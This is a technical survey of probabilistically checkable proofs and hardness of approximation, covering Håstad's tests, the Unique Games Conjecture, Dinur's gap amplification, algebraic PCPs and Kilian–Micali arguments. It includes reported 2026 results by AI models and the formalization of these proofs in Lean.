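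The verifier picks an edge of the instance and then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a random function f of Bob's label and a random function g of Alice's label.
2. It builds a third function h, also of Alice's label. For each label a, it sets h(a) = f(b) + g(a) modulo 2, where b is the one answer of Bob's that is compatible with a. It then flips each value of h with probability ε.
3. It looks up f in Bob's table, and g and h in Alice's, and accepts if the three bits add up to 0 modulo 2.

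An honest prover fails only if the verifier happened to flip h at the label that Alice is really using, which has probability ε.

The flips are meant to catch tables that are linear but encode no single label. Without them, a dishonest prover could list, for each function, the sum of its values over 301 different labels, and a suitable pair of such tables would always pass. With ε = 0.01, each of the 301 values in the sum may be flipped, and the tables pass only about 50.1 percent of the time. Tables that pass noticeably more than half the time must therefore resemble sums over a few labels. Alice and Bob could then each pick one of those labels at random and win the Label Cover game more often than is possible for a false claim. A table of zeros would still pass every check, so Håstad had the verifier read only one entry for each pair of functions f and f + 1 and infer the other by adding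 1.

Neither figure can be improved with checks of this form. Random bits satisfy half of such equations on average, so the error cannot fall below 1/2. If completeness were exactly 1, every true claim would give a solvable system of linear equations. Gaussian elimination solves such systems in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. For a similar reason, any verifier with completeness 1 must read at least three bits. Checks on two bits can be written as clauses with two entries, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some assignment satisfies all of them.

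### Seven eighths

Håstad's equations turn directly into clauses. The equation x + y + z = 1 modulo 2 rules out four of the eight settings of its variables, and one clause can exclude each of them:

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z)

A setting that satisfies the equation satisfies all four clauses, and any other setting violates exactly one. If the claim is true, some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the equations, and so at least 1 − ε/4 of the clauses. If it is false, every assignment violates at least 1/2 − ε of the equations. It then satisfies at most

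1 − (1/2 − ε)/4 = 7/8 + ε/4

of the clauses. Approximating MAX-3SAT within any factor better than 7/8 is therefore NP-hard. A random assignment already reaches 7/8 on average for clauses like these, and an algorithm can match this without luck by fixing the variables one at a time so that the expected number never drops.

*An Exposition of Dinur-Khot-Kindler-Minzer-Safra’s Proof* reports that Håstad used a different test to prove the same limit for fully satisfiable formulas. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an assignment that beats random guessing by a fixed margin, even when a perfect assignment is known to exist.

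### Where the method stopped

For Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, Håstad's method left a gap between the best known algorithm and the best hardness result. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm from the 1990s gives each vertex a unit vector and spreads the vectors of adjacent vertices as far apart as it can. It then cuts space in two with a random plane through the origin. If two adjacent vertices have vectors at an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/π. Their edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total that the algorithm maximized when it placed the vectors, and that total is at least as large as the maximum cut. The probability of separation is always at least 0.878 times the edge's contribution, with the worst case at about 134 degrees, so the algorithm guarantees 87.8 percent of the best cut.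 The hardness result ruled out only factors above 16/17, or about 0.941.

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close this gap and many others. A unique game is a Label Cover instance in which each constraint is a one-to-one matching, so the label at one end of an edge determines the only acceptable label at the other. An example with labels 0, 1 and 2 is

x₂ = x₁ + 1, x₃ = x₂ + 1, x₁ = x₃ + 2 (modulo 3).

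If x₁ = 0, then x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 2, but the last equation then gives x₁ = 1. The other two values of x₁ fail in the same way, so at most two of the three constraints can hold at once.

A unique game with a perfect solution is easy to solve, because one can try every label for a single vertex and follow the labels it forces on the others. But if even 1 percent of the constraints have to fail, a long chain of forced labels will probably cross a failing constraint, and every label after it may be wrong. Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is some number of labels for which it is NP-hard to tell unique games of value at least 1 − ε from those of value at most ε.

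Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed that Goemans and Williamson's ratio is the best possible if the conjecture is true. Their verifier reads two bits from long-code tables, at positions chosen to differ in about 84 percent of their coordinates, and accepts if the bits differ. A table that encodes a single label passes about 84 percent of the time. A table that works like a majority vote passes about 74 percent of the time, and by a theorem about majority votes, no table can do much better unless a few labels have a large influence on it. Before rounding, the ratio of the second pass rate to the first is 0.878, which is Goemans and Williamson's ratio. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Raghavendra extended this result to every constraint satisfaction problem. If the conjecture holds, the natural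 algorithm for each such problem, which relaxes it to vectors and rounds them, is optimal. The conjecture also implies that the simple factor-2 algorithm for vertex cover is the best possible.

### The 2-to-2 theorem

A series of papers completed in 2018 proved a weaker statement, in which each label allows two labels at the other end of an edge instead of one. In these 2-to-2 games, the constraint on an edge groups the labels at each end into pairs and matches each pair at one end with a pair at the other. Two labels satisfy the constraint if they belong to matched pairs. The papers showed that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish 2-to-2 games with value at least 1 − ε from those with value at most ε.

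The number two comes from linear algebra. The prover supplies linear functions on small subspaces of a vector space over the field with two elements, and the verifier checks that they agree where the subspaces overlap. A linear function on a subspace has exactly two extensions to a subspace one dimension larger, because the extension leaves one bit free. Khot (2019) explains in *On the Proof of the 2-to-2 Games Conjecture* that the argument depends on expansion in the Grassmann graph, whose vertices are these subspaces. Expansion measures how many edges leave a set of vertices.

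The theorem also implies a hardness result for unique games. The labels in two matched pairs can be matched one to one in two ways, straight or crossed, so each 2-to-2 constraint can be replaced by two unique constraints, one for each matching. A labelling that satisfied the old constraint satisfies exactly one of the new ones, and one that violated it satisfies neither. This halves the value, so it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games of value about 1/2 from those of value close to 0. Khot's conjecture requires the same hardness with a value close to 1 in place of 1/2. *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, discusses whether the field had come halfway to proving the conjecture.

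The 2-to-2 theorem improved the hardness result for vertex cover, showing that approximation within any factor below √2, or about 1.414, is NP-hard. It did less for graph colouring. Most colouring results need completeness of exactly 1, which the 2018 proof cannot reach because it starts from Håstad's linear equations.

### September and October 2026

On the morning of September 11, 2026, a friend messaged Dor Minzer of MIT to ask whether he was close to settling the Unique Games Conjecture. More messages followed with the rumour that OpenAI had a proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026). Minzer, Fei and Wang hurried to publish their own result.

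Fei and two colleagues proved that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to tell 4-to-1 games of value exactly 1 from those of value at most ε. In a 4-to-1 game, each of Bob's labels is compatible with four of Alice's. To get completeness 1, they started from quadratic equations, which Gaussian elimination cannot solve. The Grassmann test handles only linear equations, so they put a third verifier between the outer and inner verifiers. Like table B in the exponentially long proof of 1992, it makes the equations linear by working with products of bits. The products of all pairs of bits form a grid of rank 1, and a test for low rank gives evidence that a prover's grid has this form. Converting the equations destroyed another property that the composition needs, and they restored it with a modified form of parallel repetition.

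One consequence concerns graph colouring, in which no edge may join two vertices of the same colour. Even when a graph is guaranteed to be colourable with three colours, finding a colouring with any fixed number of colours is NP-hard. Previously this was known only for up to five colours. The best algorithms still use a number of colours that grows roughly as the fifth root of the number of vertices.

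On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. One of them, dated September 23, proves the Unique Games Conjecture. According to its abstract in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the result is a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT to unique games with completeness at least 1 − ε and soundness error at most δ, for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2. In *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of the release, Xie (2026) counts 475 files in the Lean version, which covers the full statement and includes proofs of the PCP theorem and Håstad's theorem.

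The new ingredient, which Xie calls a "latent alphabet gadget", is meant to avoid the factor of 1/2 that the 2-to-2 theorem loses. The gadget has a large space V of bit strings that contains the much smaller space K of answers, and a nonlinear function C, the decoder, that maps V to K. Adding an element of K to C's input adds the same element to its output. The gadget also has a distribution of random noise on V. Adding this noise to a random input rarely changes C's output, so an honest prover who uses C nearly always gives matching answers. But for any family of linear functions that retains a large rank on K, the noise changes the output with probability at least 1/8, which exposes a prover who uses such a family.

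Majority votes help show how this is possible, although the gadget does not use them. Flipping all of 101 bits flips their majority, just as adding an element of K shifts C's output. Flipping one random bit changes the majority only about 8 percent of the time, but always changes the parity. A nonlinear function such as majority can therefore be much steadier than a linear one such as parity under the same noise. The actual decoder is built from the products x₂x₃, x₁x₃ and x₁x₂ over a larger field. The quadratic part cancels along the noise directions, and the construction nests many copies. In 2018, Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed reaching the same goal with higher-degree tests, but could not compose them with the rest of the proof. OpenAI's model kept the degree at two and changed the noise, so the 2018 theorem about the Grassmann graph applies without modification.

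According to Xie, the number of labels in the reduction and the exponent of its running time grow like a tower of powers as the permitted error shrinks. Some growth was unavoidable, because Arora, Barak and Steurer had already found an algorithm for unique games that runs in time 2 to a small power of n, and that power shrinks with ε. A reduction with a modest fixed exponent would have turned their algorithm into an implausibly fast one for 3SAT.

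OpenAI released direct proofs of several consequences at the same time. The proofs start from Label Cover and do not use the unique games theorem, so the limits for Max-Cut and vertex cover now have two separate derivations.

| Problem | Best known guarantee | NP-hard before autumn 2026 | NP-hard now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 of the maximum | above 0.941 | above 0.878 |
| Vertex cover | 2 times the minimum | below 1.414 | below 2 |
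| Colouring a 3-colourable graph | about n^0.2 colours | 5 colours | any fixed number |

Another of the direct proofs deals with Min-UnCut, which asks for a division that leaves as few edges as possible uncut. It has the same best solutions as Max-Cut, but approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard. If the best division leaves 10 edges of a million uncut, a division that leaves 1,000 uncut is nearly optimal for Max-Cut but has 100 times the minimum for Min-UnCut.

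These limits apply to the worst graphs, and restricted graphs can be easier. For graphs in which no vertex has more than d edges, Buhai and colleagues improve on Goemans and Williamson by an amount of order 1/(d log d). They also show that if unique games are hard, no efficient algorithm can gain more than about (log d)²/d on these graphs.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out polynomial time, if P ≠ NP, but does not determine how much more time a problem needs. Researchers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for that since 1999. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the original form: there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3SAT on n variables in time 2^(cn), ignoring factors polynomial in the formula's length.

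An OpenAI model found a refutation on October 16, 2026, and Lean confirmed it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI announced it on October 26, the same day that Anthropic announced a refutation by one of its own models. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, told AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview that The Standard printed. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

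2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The algorithms also count the satisfying assignments of formulas with clauses of any fixed length. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

The saving grows very slowly with the number of variables, n. If one ignores the constant hidden in the O and takes logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 97 percent of n for a million variables. It is still 66 percent of n for 2^100 variables, more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that, in general, a bound of this type does not show whether an algorithm beats older ones on any input small enough to write down.

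The refutation removes the support for many lower bounds on running time. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could be affected, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Some of these bounds are now known to be false. For example, vertex cover has an algorithm with running time 2^(o(n)), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Cluster Editing asks whether k edge changes can split a graph into separate cliques. For more than a decade, the best algorithm took about 1.62^k time, and the hypothesis implied that no algorithm could take c^k time for c close enough to 1. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now achieves c^k for every c > 1, multiplied by a polynomial in n.

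Other lower bounds no longer have a proof but have not been refuted. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems whose solution must be a connected set of vertices. The natural way to express connectedness as a 3SAT formula takes about n log n variables. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor of only √(log n)/log log n, which is less than the factor of log n that the encoding adds.

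Brunner and colleagues show that most of the old theory still holds under a weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. The modern form of this hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. A typical lower bound of 2^(√n) for a problem on planar graphs becomes 2^(n^(1/2−ε)). Lower bounds that depend on logarithmic factors in the exponent don't carry over.

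The NP-hardness results in this section do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Each uses a polynomial-time reduction, which remains correct however fast 3SAT can be solved, and assumes P ≠ NP to conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The limits of 7/8, 0.878 and 2 are therefore unaffected. Claims that beating such a limit takes nearly exponential time did depend on the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues recover such a claim for MAX-3SAT from the weaker hypothesis, using a version of the PCP theorem in which the proof is only slightly longer than the original witness. They also recover a lower bound for approximating the densest set of k vertices in a graph, but that reduction takes more than polynomial time, so it does not establish NP-hardness.

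### If P equals NP

The P versus NP question was still open on November 28, 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported speculation that AI might settle it, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) calls a "warmup" for P ≠ NP in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, came five days earlier. They show that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, though the lower bounds are still well short of exponential.

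A proof that P ≠ NP would make every hardness result above unconditional. If P = NP, the reductions would still be correct, but they would no longer show that anything is hard. Polynomial-time algorithms could distinguish the two sides of every gap and find the largest cut and the smallest vertex cover exactly. NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)] would hold trivially, because the verifier could ignore the proof and decide the claim alone.

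A proof that P = NP might change little in practice. Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of Basu and Sabin's article, cautions that such a proof might not supply a method fast enough to use. In that case, people would keep using Goemans and Williamson's algorithm, and a verifier without time to run the new method would still need a prover.

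## Simpler proofs and shorter checkable proofs, 2004 to 2026

The 1992 proof creates its gap in one large step, by encoding the whole witness as a polynomial. In April 2005 Irit Dinur circulated a proof that widens the gap gradually and replaces most of the algebra with operations on graphs. The journal version, *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (2007), starts from a constraint graph. Each vertex is a variable that takes a label from a fixed alphabet, and each edge carries a constraint on the labels at its two ends. In 3-colouring, for example, the labels are three colours, and each edge requires its two ends to have different colours.

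If no labelling satisfies all m constraints, then every labelling violates at least one, so the violated fraction is at least 1/m. Each round of Dinur's procedure at least doubles this fraction until it reaches a fixed constant α. With a million constraints, the fraction is at least 1 in 1,000,000 at the start and at least about 1 in 1,000 after ten rounds. After 20 rounds it must have reached α. If some labelling satisfies every constraint at the start, the graph remains satisfiable after every round.

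Each round multiplies the size of the graph by at most a constant C. After log₂ m rounds the size has grown by a factor of at most C^(log₂ m) = m^(log₂ C), so the final graph has polynomial size. As with the gap version of 3SAT, a verifier can then check random edges, and a constant number of checks brings its error below 1/2.

### One round of amplification

The round first makes the graph regular, meaning that every vertex has the same number of edges, and expanding, meaning that many edges leave every set of at most half the vertices. Dinur replaces a vertex that has k edges with k copies, one per edge, and joins the copies by a small expanding graph whose constraints require equal labels. A prover who gives the copies different labels violates many of these constraints. She then adds an expanding graph on all the vertices, with constraints that always hold, and a loop from each vertex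 to itself. These changes reduce the violated fraction by only a constant factor.

The next step, called graph powering, combines constraints along walks of t steps. Each vertex now has a list of labels, one for every vertex within t/2 steps of it. The verifier picks a random walk and checks that the lists at its two ends agree where they overlap and satisfy the old constraints there. A long walk is more likely than a single edge to include a violated constraint.

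A ring of 101 vertices illustrates this, although a ring is not an expander. Each vertex gets one of two colours, and neighbours must differ. Since 101 is odd, the best colouring has one bad edge, whose two ends share a colour. Each vertex is then given a list of colours for all vertices within five steps, alternating outward from its own colour, and the new test compares the lists of vertices ten steps apart. In the best colouring, the ten pairs with the bad edge between them have lists that conflict at the vertex halfway, so the fraction of violated constraints rises from 1/101 to 10/101.

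The lists don't have to come from a single colouring, however. Each list could colour its own vertex red and alternate colours outwards from there. The lists of two vertices ten steps apart would then both colour the vertex halfway between them blue, and no comparison would fail. The loops prevent this because they let a walk stay where it is for a step, so the verifier also compares vertices nine steps apart, whose lists disagree.

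In the general proof, Dinur extracts an ordinary labelling from the lists by a vote. Each vertex v gets the label that vertices at the end of a random walk of about t/2 steps from v most often give it. If the claim is false, this labelling violates some of the old constraints. When a walk crosses a violated edge near its middle, there is a constant chance that the lists at both ends contain the winning labels for that edge, and then the check fails. Expansion spreads these crossings over many walks. Powering therefore multiplies the fraction of violated constraints by √t, up to a constant factor, as long as the original fraction is below 1/t.

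Powering also enlarges the alphabet, since each label is now a long list. Composition shrinks the alphabet to eight labels by adding a second proof that the verifier would have accepted its answers. This step again reduces the violated fraction by a constant factor. The second proof concerns a single constraint, whose size does not depend on m, so it can be extremely inefficient without affecting the result.

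Dinur chooses t large enough for the gain from powering to outweigh the losses. If the constant factors reduced the fraction by a factor of 10, √t would have to be 20 to double it, and t would be 400. In a graph with ten edges at each vertex, powering would then multiply the number of edges by 10^399 in every round. This factor is still a constant, so the proof is correct, but nobody could write out the resulting graph.

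Radhakrishnan and Sudan call Dinur's construction "dramatically simple" in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (2006). Guruswami, Opršal and Sandeep later simplified its composition step in *Revisiting Alphabet Reduction in Dinur's PCP* by using the long code directly.

### Checking a text without reading it

In composition, the inner proof must show that the labels already written down are acceptable, not merely that acceptable labels exist. Ben-Sasson, Goldreich, Harsha, Sudan and Vadhan called such a proof a PCP of proximity. Harsha (2004) presents their joint work in *Robust PCPs of Proximity and Shorter PCPs*. Dinur and Reingold independently defined the same object and called it an assignment tester.

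The verifier can query both a text and a proof about it, and queries to either count toward the same limit. If the text has the required property, some proof makes the verifier always accept. If a fraction δ of the text would have to change for it to have the property, the verifier rejects with probability at least a constant times δ, whatever the proof contains. In the low-degree test of 1992, for example, the text is a table of values and the proof is the list of polynomials for all the lines.

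The inner verifier may still accept a text with a single wrong bit. For composition, the outer verifier must therefore be robust, meaning that when the claim is false, the answers it receives are on average far from any it would accept. The inner verifier can then detect the errors by sampling the outer proof directly. To get the same effect, Arora and Safra had to encode every answer separately with an error-correcting code.

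A judge can also use a PCP of proximity to check a large body of data. The 1991 checker of Babai and colleagues needed its input in encoded form. A PCP of proximity works with unencoded data, but the judge learns only that the data are close to data with the required property, which is not enough when one changed record in a million matters.

### How long the proof becomes

A checkable proof of polynomial length can still be far too long. If a formal proof has a million symbols, even squaring its length gives a trillion symbols. Researchers therefore looked for checkable proofs of quasi-linear length, meaning n times a fixed power of log n, where n is the length of the original proof.

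In 2004, Harsha and his co-authors built proofs of length n·2^((log n)^ε), for any ε > 0, that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits. Ben-Sasson and Sudan built shorter proofs, of quasi-linear length, but their verifier reads a number of bits that grows as a power of log n.

Dinur combined amplification with Ben-Sasson and Sudan's construction. She first turned the construction into a constraint graph in which a false claim violates a fraction 1/(log n)^c of the constraints before any amplification. The graph then needs only about log log n rounds of amplification, which lengthen the proof by another power of log n. If n is 2^40, about a trillion, and c is 2, the fraction starts at 1 in 1,600, and 11 doublings are enough instead of 40.

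Most hardness proofs need a checker that reads only two labels, as in Label Cover, and has an error close to 0. Parallel repetition achieves this, but using k copies raises the length of the PCP to the power k. Moshkovitz and Raz found a much shorter construction in 2008, and *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) reduced the length to quasi-linear.

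| Construction | Length | What the verifier reads | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsha and co-authors | n·2^((log n)^ε) | a constant number of bits | any fixed constant |
| Ben-Sasson and Sudan | n·(log n)^c | a power of log n bits | constant |
| Dinur | n·(log n)^c | a constant number of bits | 1/2 |
| Moshkovitz and Raz | n·2^(O(√(log n))) | two labels | any fixed constant, or slowly falling |
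| Bafna and colleagues | n·(log n)^c | two labels | any fixed constant |

These formulas describe growth rates and are a poor guide to actual sizes. For n = 2^40, the factor 2^(√(log n)) is about 80, while (log n)³ is 64,000. Ignoring hidden constants, (log n)³ becomes the smaller factor only when n exceeds about 2^850. A quasi-linear proof could therefore still be too long to write for any claim of realistic size.

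### High-dimensional expanders

More graph powering could not have brought the soundness error in Dinur's proof close to 0. Andrej Bogdanov showed this using an expander graph with no short cycles, where each vertex gets one of two colours and neighbours must differ. Every colouring violates this rule on nearly half of the edges. Powering with parameter t makes each vertex list colours for its whole neighbourhood of radius t/2. That neighbourhood is a tree, so it has exactly two valid colourings. If every vertex picks one of the two at random, any two overlapping lists agree with probability 1/2. The soundness error therefore stays at 1/2 or more for every t below a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of vertices.

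High-dimensional expanders are sparse expanding graphs with many overlapping cliques and many short cycles. In suitable ones, if lists of labels for the cliques mostly agree locally, they must come mostly from a single labelling. Several papers from 2024 proved that such graphs exist and that a two-query test on these lists can have arbitrarily small error. To use this test, Bafna and colleagues had to move an arbitrary set of constraints onto a graph of this kind.

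They did so by having each vertex send its label across the new graph to the vertex that shares an old constraint with it. Each vertex's new label records everything the vertex sent and received, and the new constraints check that the records at the two ends of each edge match. If each message followed a single path of about log n steps, one false record along the way could corrupt it, and the fraction of violated constraints would shrink by a factor of about log n.

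Instead, a group of vertices holds each message and passes it to the next group, where each vertex keeps the version it receives most often. A prover then has to falsify a constant fraction of the edges to corrupt more than a few messages. The method comes from research on networks that keep working when some of their connections are faulty. In an appendix, Zhiwei Yun constructs the graphs the method needs.

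The 2024 paper also showed that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, beating 7/8 for MAX-3SAT by a fixed margin would take time at least 2^(n/(log n)^C) for some constant C. The refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026 removed the support for this bound but did not disprove it, because the new algorithms are slower than the bound when C is above 1/2.

Researchers also want an error that shrinks as n grows. According to the Sliding Scale Conjecture, a constant number of queries is enough for any error down to 1/poly(n), with an alphabet whose size is polynomial in 1/error. The closest known construction reaches errors this small, but its number of queries grows as a power of log log n. Asadi and colleagues point out that proving the conjecture would improve their protocols for provers who leak information to each other.

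### One composition, then none

In November 2025, a group that included Madhu Sudan, who co-wrote the algebraic proof of 1992, posted the first proof of the PCP theorem that uses only one composition. The 1992 proof uses two, and Dinur's uses one in every round. Their paper, *Ideals, Macaulay Bases, and PCPs* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026), also replaces sum-check, which earlier proofs had used to check all the constraints at once.

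They illustrate the method with 3-colouring, using the numbers −1, 0 and 1 as colours. The prover encodes the colouring as a polynomial χ. The product χ(χ − 1)(χ + 1) is 0 at a vertex exactly when χ gives that vertex one of the three colours. Two colours differ exactly when their difference is −2, −1, 1 or 2, so another product is 0 on every edge whose endpoints have different colours. The verifier therefore has to check that certain polynomials are 0 at every point of some set.

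For a grid of 0/1 points, Ben-Sasson and Sudan had found a direct way to do this. Take P(x, y) = x²y − xy², which is 0 at all four points where x and y are 0 or 1. It can be written as

x²y − xy² = y·(x² − x) − x·(y² − y).

Both brackets are 0 on the grid, so any polynomial of this form is 0 there. Conversely, every polynomial that is 0 on the grid can be written this way, using no terms of higher degree than its own. The prover supplies the multipliers, here y and −x, and the verifier checks the identity at a random point. At (5, 10) both sides equal −250. If P were nonzero anywhere on the grid, no multipliers would make the identity true, and it would probably fail at a random point.

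With m variables there are m multipliers, so the number of queries grows with m. Amireddy and colleagues combine the multipliers into one polynomial with extra variables, which in this example is M(x, y, u, v) = uy − vx. The verifier sets u = x² − x and v = y² − y and gets the entire right-hand side from a single query to M. At (5, 10) it looks up M(5, 10, 20, 90), which is 200 − 450 = −250. Further tests check, also with a constant number of queries, that M is close to a polynomial of the right form.

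They also extend the method beyond grids. The method needs a Macaulay basis, a collection of polynomials that can serve as the brackets for the chosen set. Such a basis exists for 0/1 points whose coordinates fall into a few blocks with at most one 1 in each. On these sets, the verifier reads a constant number of constant-size symbols and tosses about s^ε coins for a claim of size s, where ε can be as small as one likes. One composition is then enough, whereas the exponentially long proof of 1992 needed about s² coins and therefore a second composition.

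In August 2026 Amireddy and colleagues removed that composition as well, in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*. The prover starts from a proof with long symbols and replaces each symbol with a codeword. This is easy for symbols that hold one field element, which are so short that even a very inefficient code keeps the proof's length polynomial. It is harder for the table of lines in the low-degree test, because each symbol there holds all the coefficients of a polynomial and the usual codes would make the proof longer than polynomial.

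The new code rewrites a polynomial in one variable as a polynomial with more variables and a much lower degree. Suppose the original polynomial has 100 coefficients, for the powers X⁰ to X⁹⁹. Let u₀ to u₉ stand for X⁰ to X⁹, and v₀ to v₉ for X⁰, X¹⁰ and so on up to X⁹⁰. X⁴⁷ becomes u₇v₄, and the whole polynomial has degree 2 in 20 variables. Over a field with q elements, its table of values has q²⁰ entries, whereas a table of all linear combinations of the 100 coefficients would have q¹⁰⁰. To find the polynomial's value at X = 3, the verifier replaces each u and v with the corresponding power of 3 and looks up the table entry for those values, using self-correction in case the entry is false.

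Full pseudocode for the verifier takes about a page, and so does the procedure for writing an honest proof. The researchers particularly wanted a short procedure for writing the proof, because earlier constructions made it hard to see what a checkable proof contains. They have also implemented both procedures in Python.

### The theorem in Lean

Troy Lee formalized the August proof, which is algebraic, in Lean in October 2026. OpenAI's Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released the same month, contains a different proof of the PCP theorem, which uses gap amplification and which Xie describes as Dinur-style. The main reduction starts from 3SAT, so a complete formalization had to include a way to create the gap.

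AI agents also formalized a central part of the proof that MIP* = RE. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports a library of 126,367 lines, which the agents wrote in weeks under supervision. They had to repair two conditions in the published theorem and several errors in its intermediate bounds. Thomas Vidick, a coauthor of the original proof, then used the library to complete a formal proof of the full result.

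### The quantum PCP conjecture

QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, with a quantum state as the witness and a quantum computer as the verifier. The quantum PCP conjecture, still open in October 2026, states that every problem in QMA has polynomial-length quantum proofs that a verifier can check by measuring a constant number of qubits. Entanglement can spread information over the whole state, so that a few qubits reveal almost nothing. Quantum mechanics also forbids copying an unknown state, so a prover cannot repeat the witness across many labels as in Dinur's proof. In 2022 three researchers proved a weaker statement that the conjecture implies (Nautilus, *Computer Science Proof Unveils Unexpected Form of Entanglement*). Sun and Vidick (2026), in *Probabilistically Checking Quantum Proofs, with Interaction*, showed that a verifier who can also question the prover needs to read only a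 power of log n qubits. Bafna, Nguyen and Zhang (2026), in *Gap Amplification for Local Hamiltonians with Combinatorial Soundness*, avoid copying the witness by distributing only ordinary information about which constraints it violates. Their method increases the fraction of constraints that every state violates, but a state may violate each of them only very slightly, and the conjecture requires a large total violation. Nobody yet knows how to compose quantum proofs.

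## Cryptographic proofs of computation, 1992 to 2026

A PCP verifier needs a proof that cannot change once the prover knows which entries the verifier will read. If the proof is a table of a billion entries on the prover's own computer, the prover can adapt its answers to the verifier's questions. The verifier could prevent this by downloading the whole table first, but that would take more work than reading the ordinary witness. It could also compare the answers with those of a second, separate prover, but a customer who rents computing time from one company doesn't have one. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how a single prover can commit to a table without sending the whole table.

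### Fixing a table with one hash

Kilian's method uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash, here 32 bytes long. There are more possible inputs than hashes, so some inputs must share a hash. The function is collision-resistant if nobody can find two such inputs in a feasible time.

The prover hashes each entry of the table, then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. In a table of eight entries, the prover can open entry 6 by sending it with three hashes: one for entry 5, one for entries 7 and 8, and one for entries 1 to 4. The verifier hashes entry 6, combines the result with these three hashes, and checks that this gives the root. To open entry 6 with a different value under the same root, the prover would need two different inputs that give the same hash at one of these steps.

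Kilian's protocol takes four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and sends it. If the function were fixed in advance, a prover could have a collision ready.
2. The prover writes out a probabilistically checkable proof, builds the hash tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses the PCP verifier's coins and sends them.
4. The prover opens the entries that these coins call for. The verifier checks the hashes and then the entries.

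For a table of 2^30 entries, one opening takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, so 100 queries take about 96 kilobytes. The table itself would take 134 megabytes even at one bit per entry. Squaring the length of the table only doubles the size of an opening.

Kilian's protocol is an argument, meaning that it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. A prover with unlimited power could find hash collisions and open any entry with any value. For a 32-byte hash, the best general attack takes about 2^128 hash computations, far more than anyone can carry out. Cryptographers do not expect to avoid this limitation, because short proofs of this kind that were sound even against unlimited provers would have consequences for complexity theory that most researchers consider very unlikely.

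### One message

Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* removed the need for a conversation between the prover and the verifier. The prover hashes the root and uses the output in place of the verifier's random coins, a technique that Fiat and Shamir had introduced in 1986. Any change to the table changes the root and therefore the coins, so the prover still has to fix the table before it learns the questions. The proof becomes a single message that anyone can check at any time.

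However, the prover can now retry in private. Suppose a false claim passes with probability one in a million. In Kilian's version the verifier sees each failure, but in Micali's a dishonest prover can change one irrelevant entry, compute new coins and repeat, succeeding after about a million attempts. Non-interactive arguments therefore need a much smaller error. With an error of 2^-100, a prover that makes 2^60 attempts has only about a 2^-40 chance of success. Some systems also require the prover to solve a hash puzzle before it gets its coins, so every retry takes more computation.

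Micali's soundness proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, a black box that gives a fresh random string for every new input. A real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can study. In *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, Guan and Yogev show that Micali's construction can work without a random oracle if the PCP has an extra soundness property and a special commitment scheme replaces the ordinary hash tree.

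Micali's certificates also cover claims that have no known short witness, such as the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment. The record of a complete search can serve as the witness, since the verifier reads only a few entries of the record's encoding. But the prover must still carry out the search, so the certificate saves only the verifier's time.

### Interactive proofs for muggles

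In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found an interactive proof for ordinary computations that needs no cryptography. They called it a proof "for muggles", people without magical powers, because the honest prover's running time is only polynomial in that of the original computation. Later versions brought the two times close together.

The computation is a circuit of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers. Let V be the multilinear extension of the values in one layer, and W that of the layer below. Then

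V(z) = Σ [add(z, a, b)·(W(a) + W(b)) + mult(z, a, b)·W(a)·W(b)],
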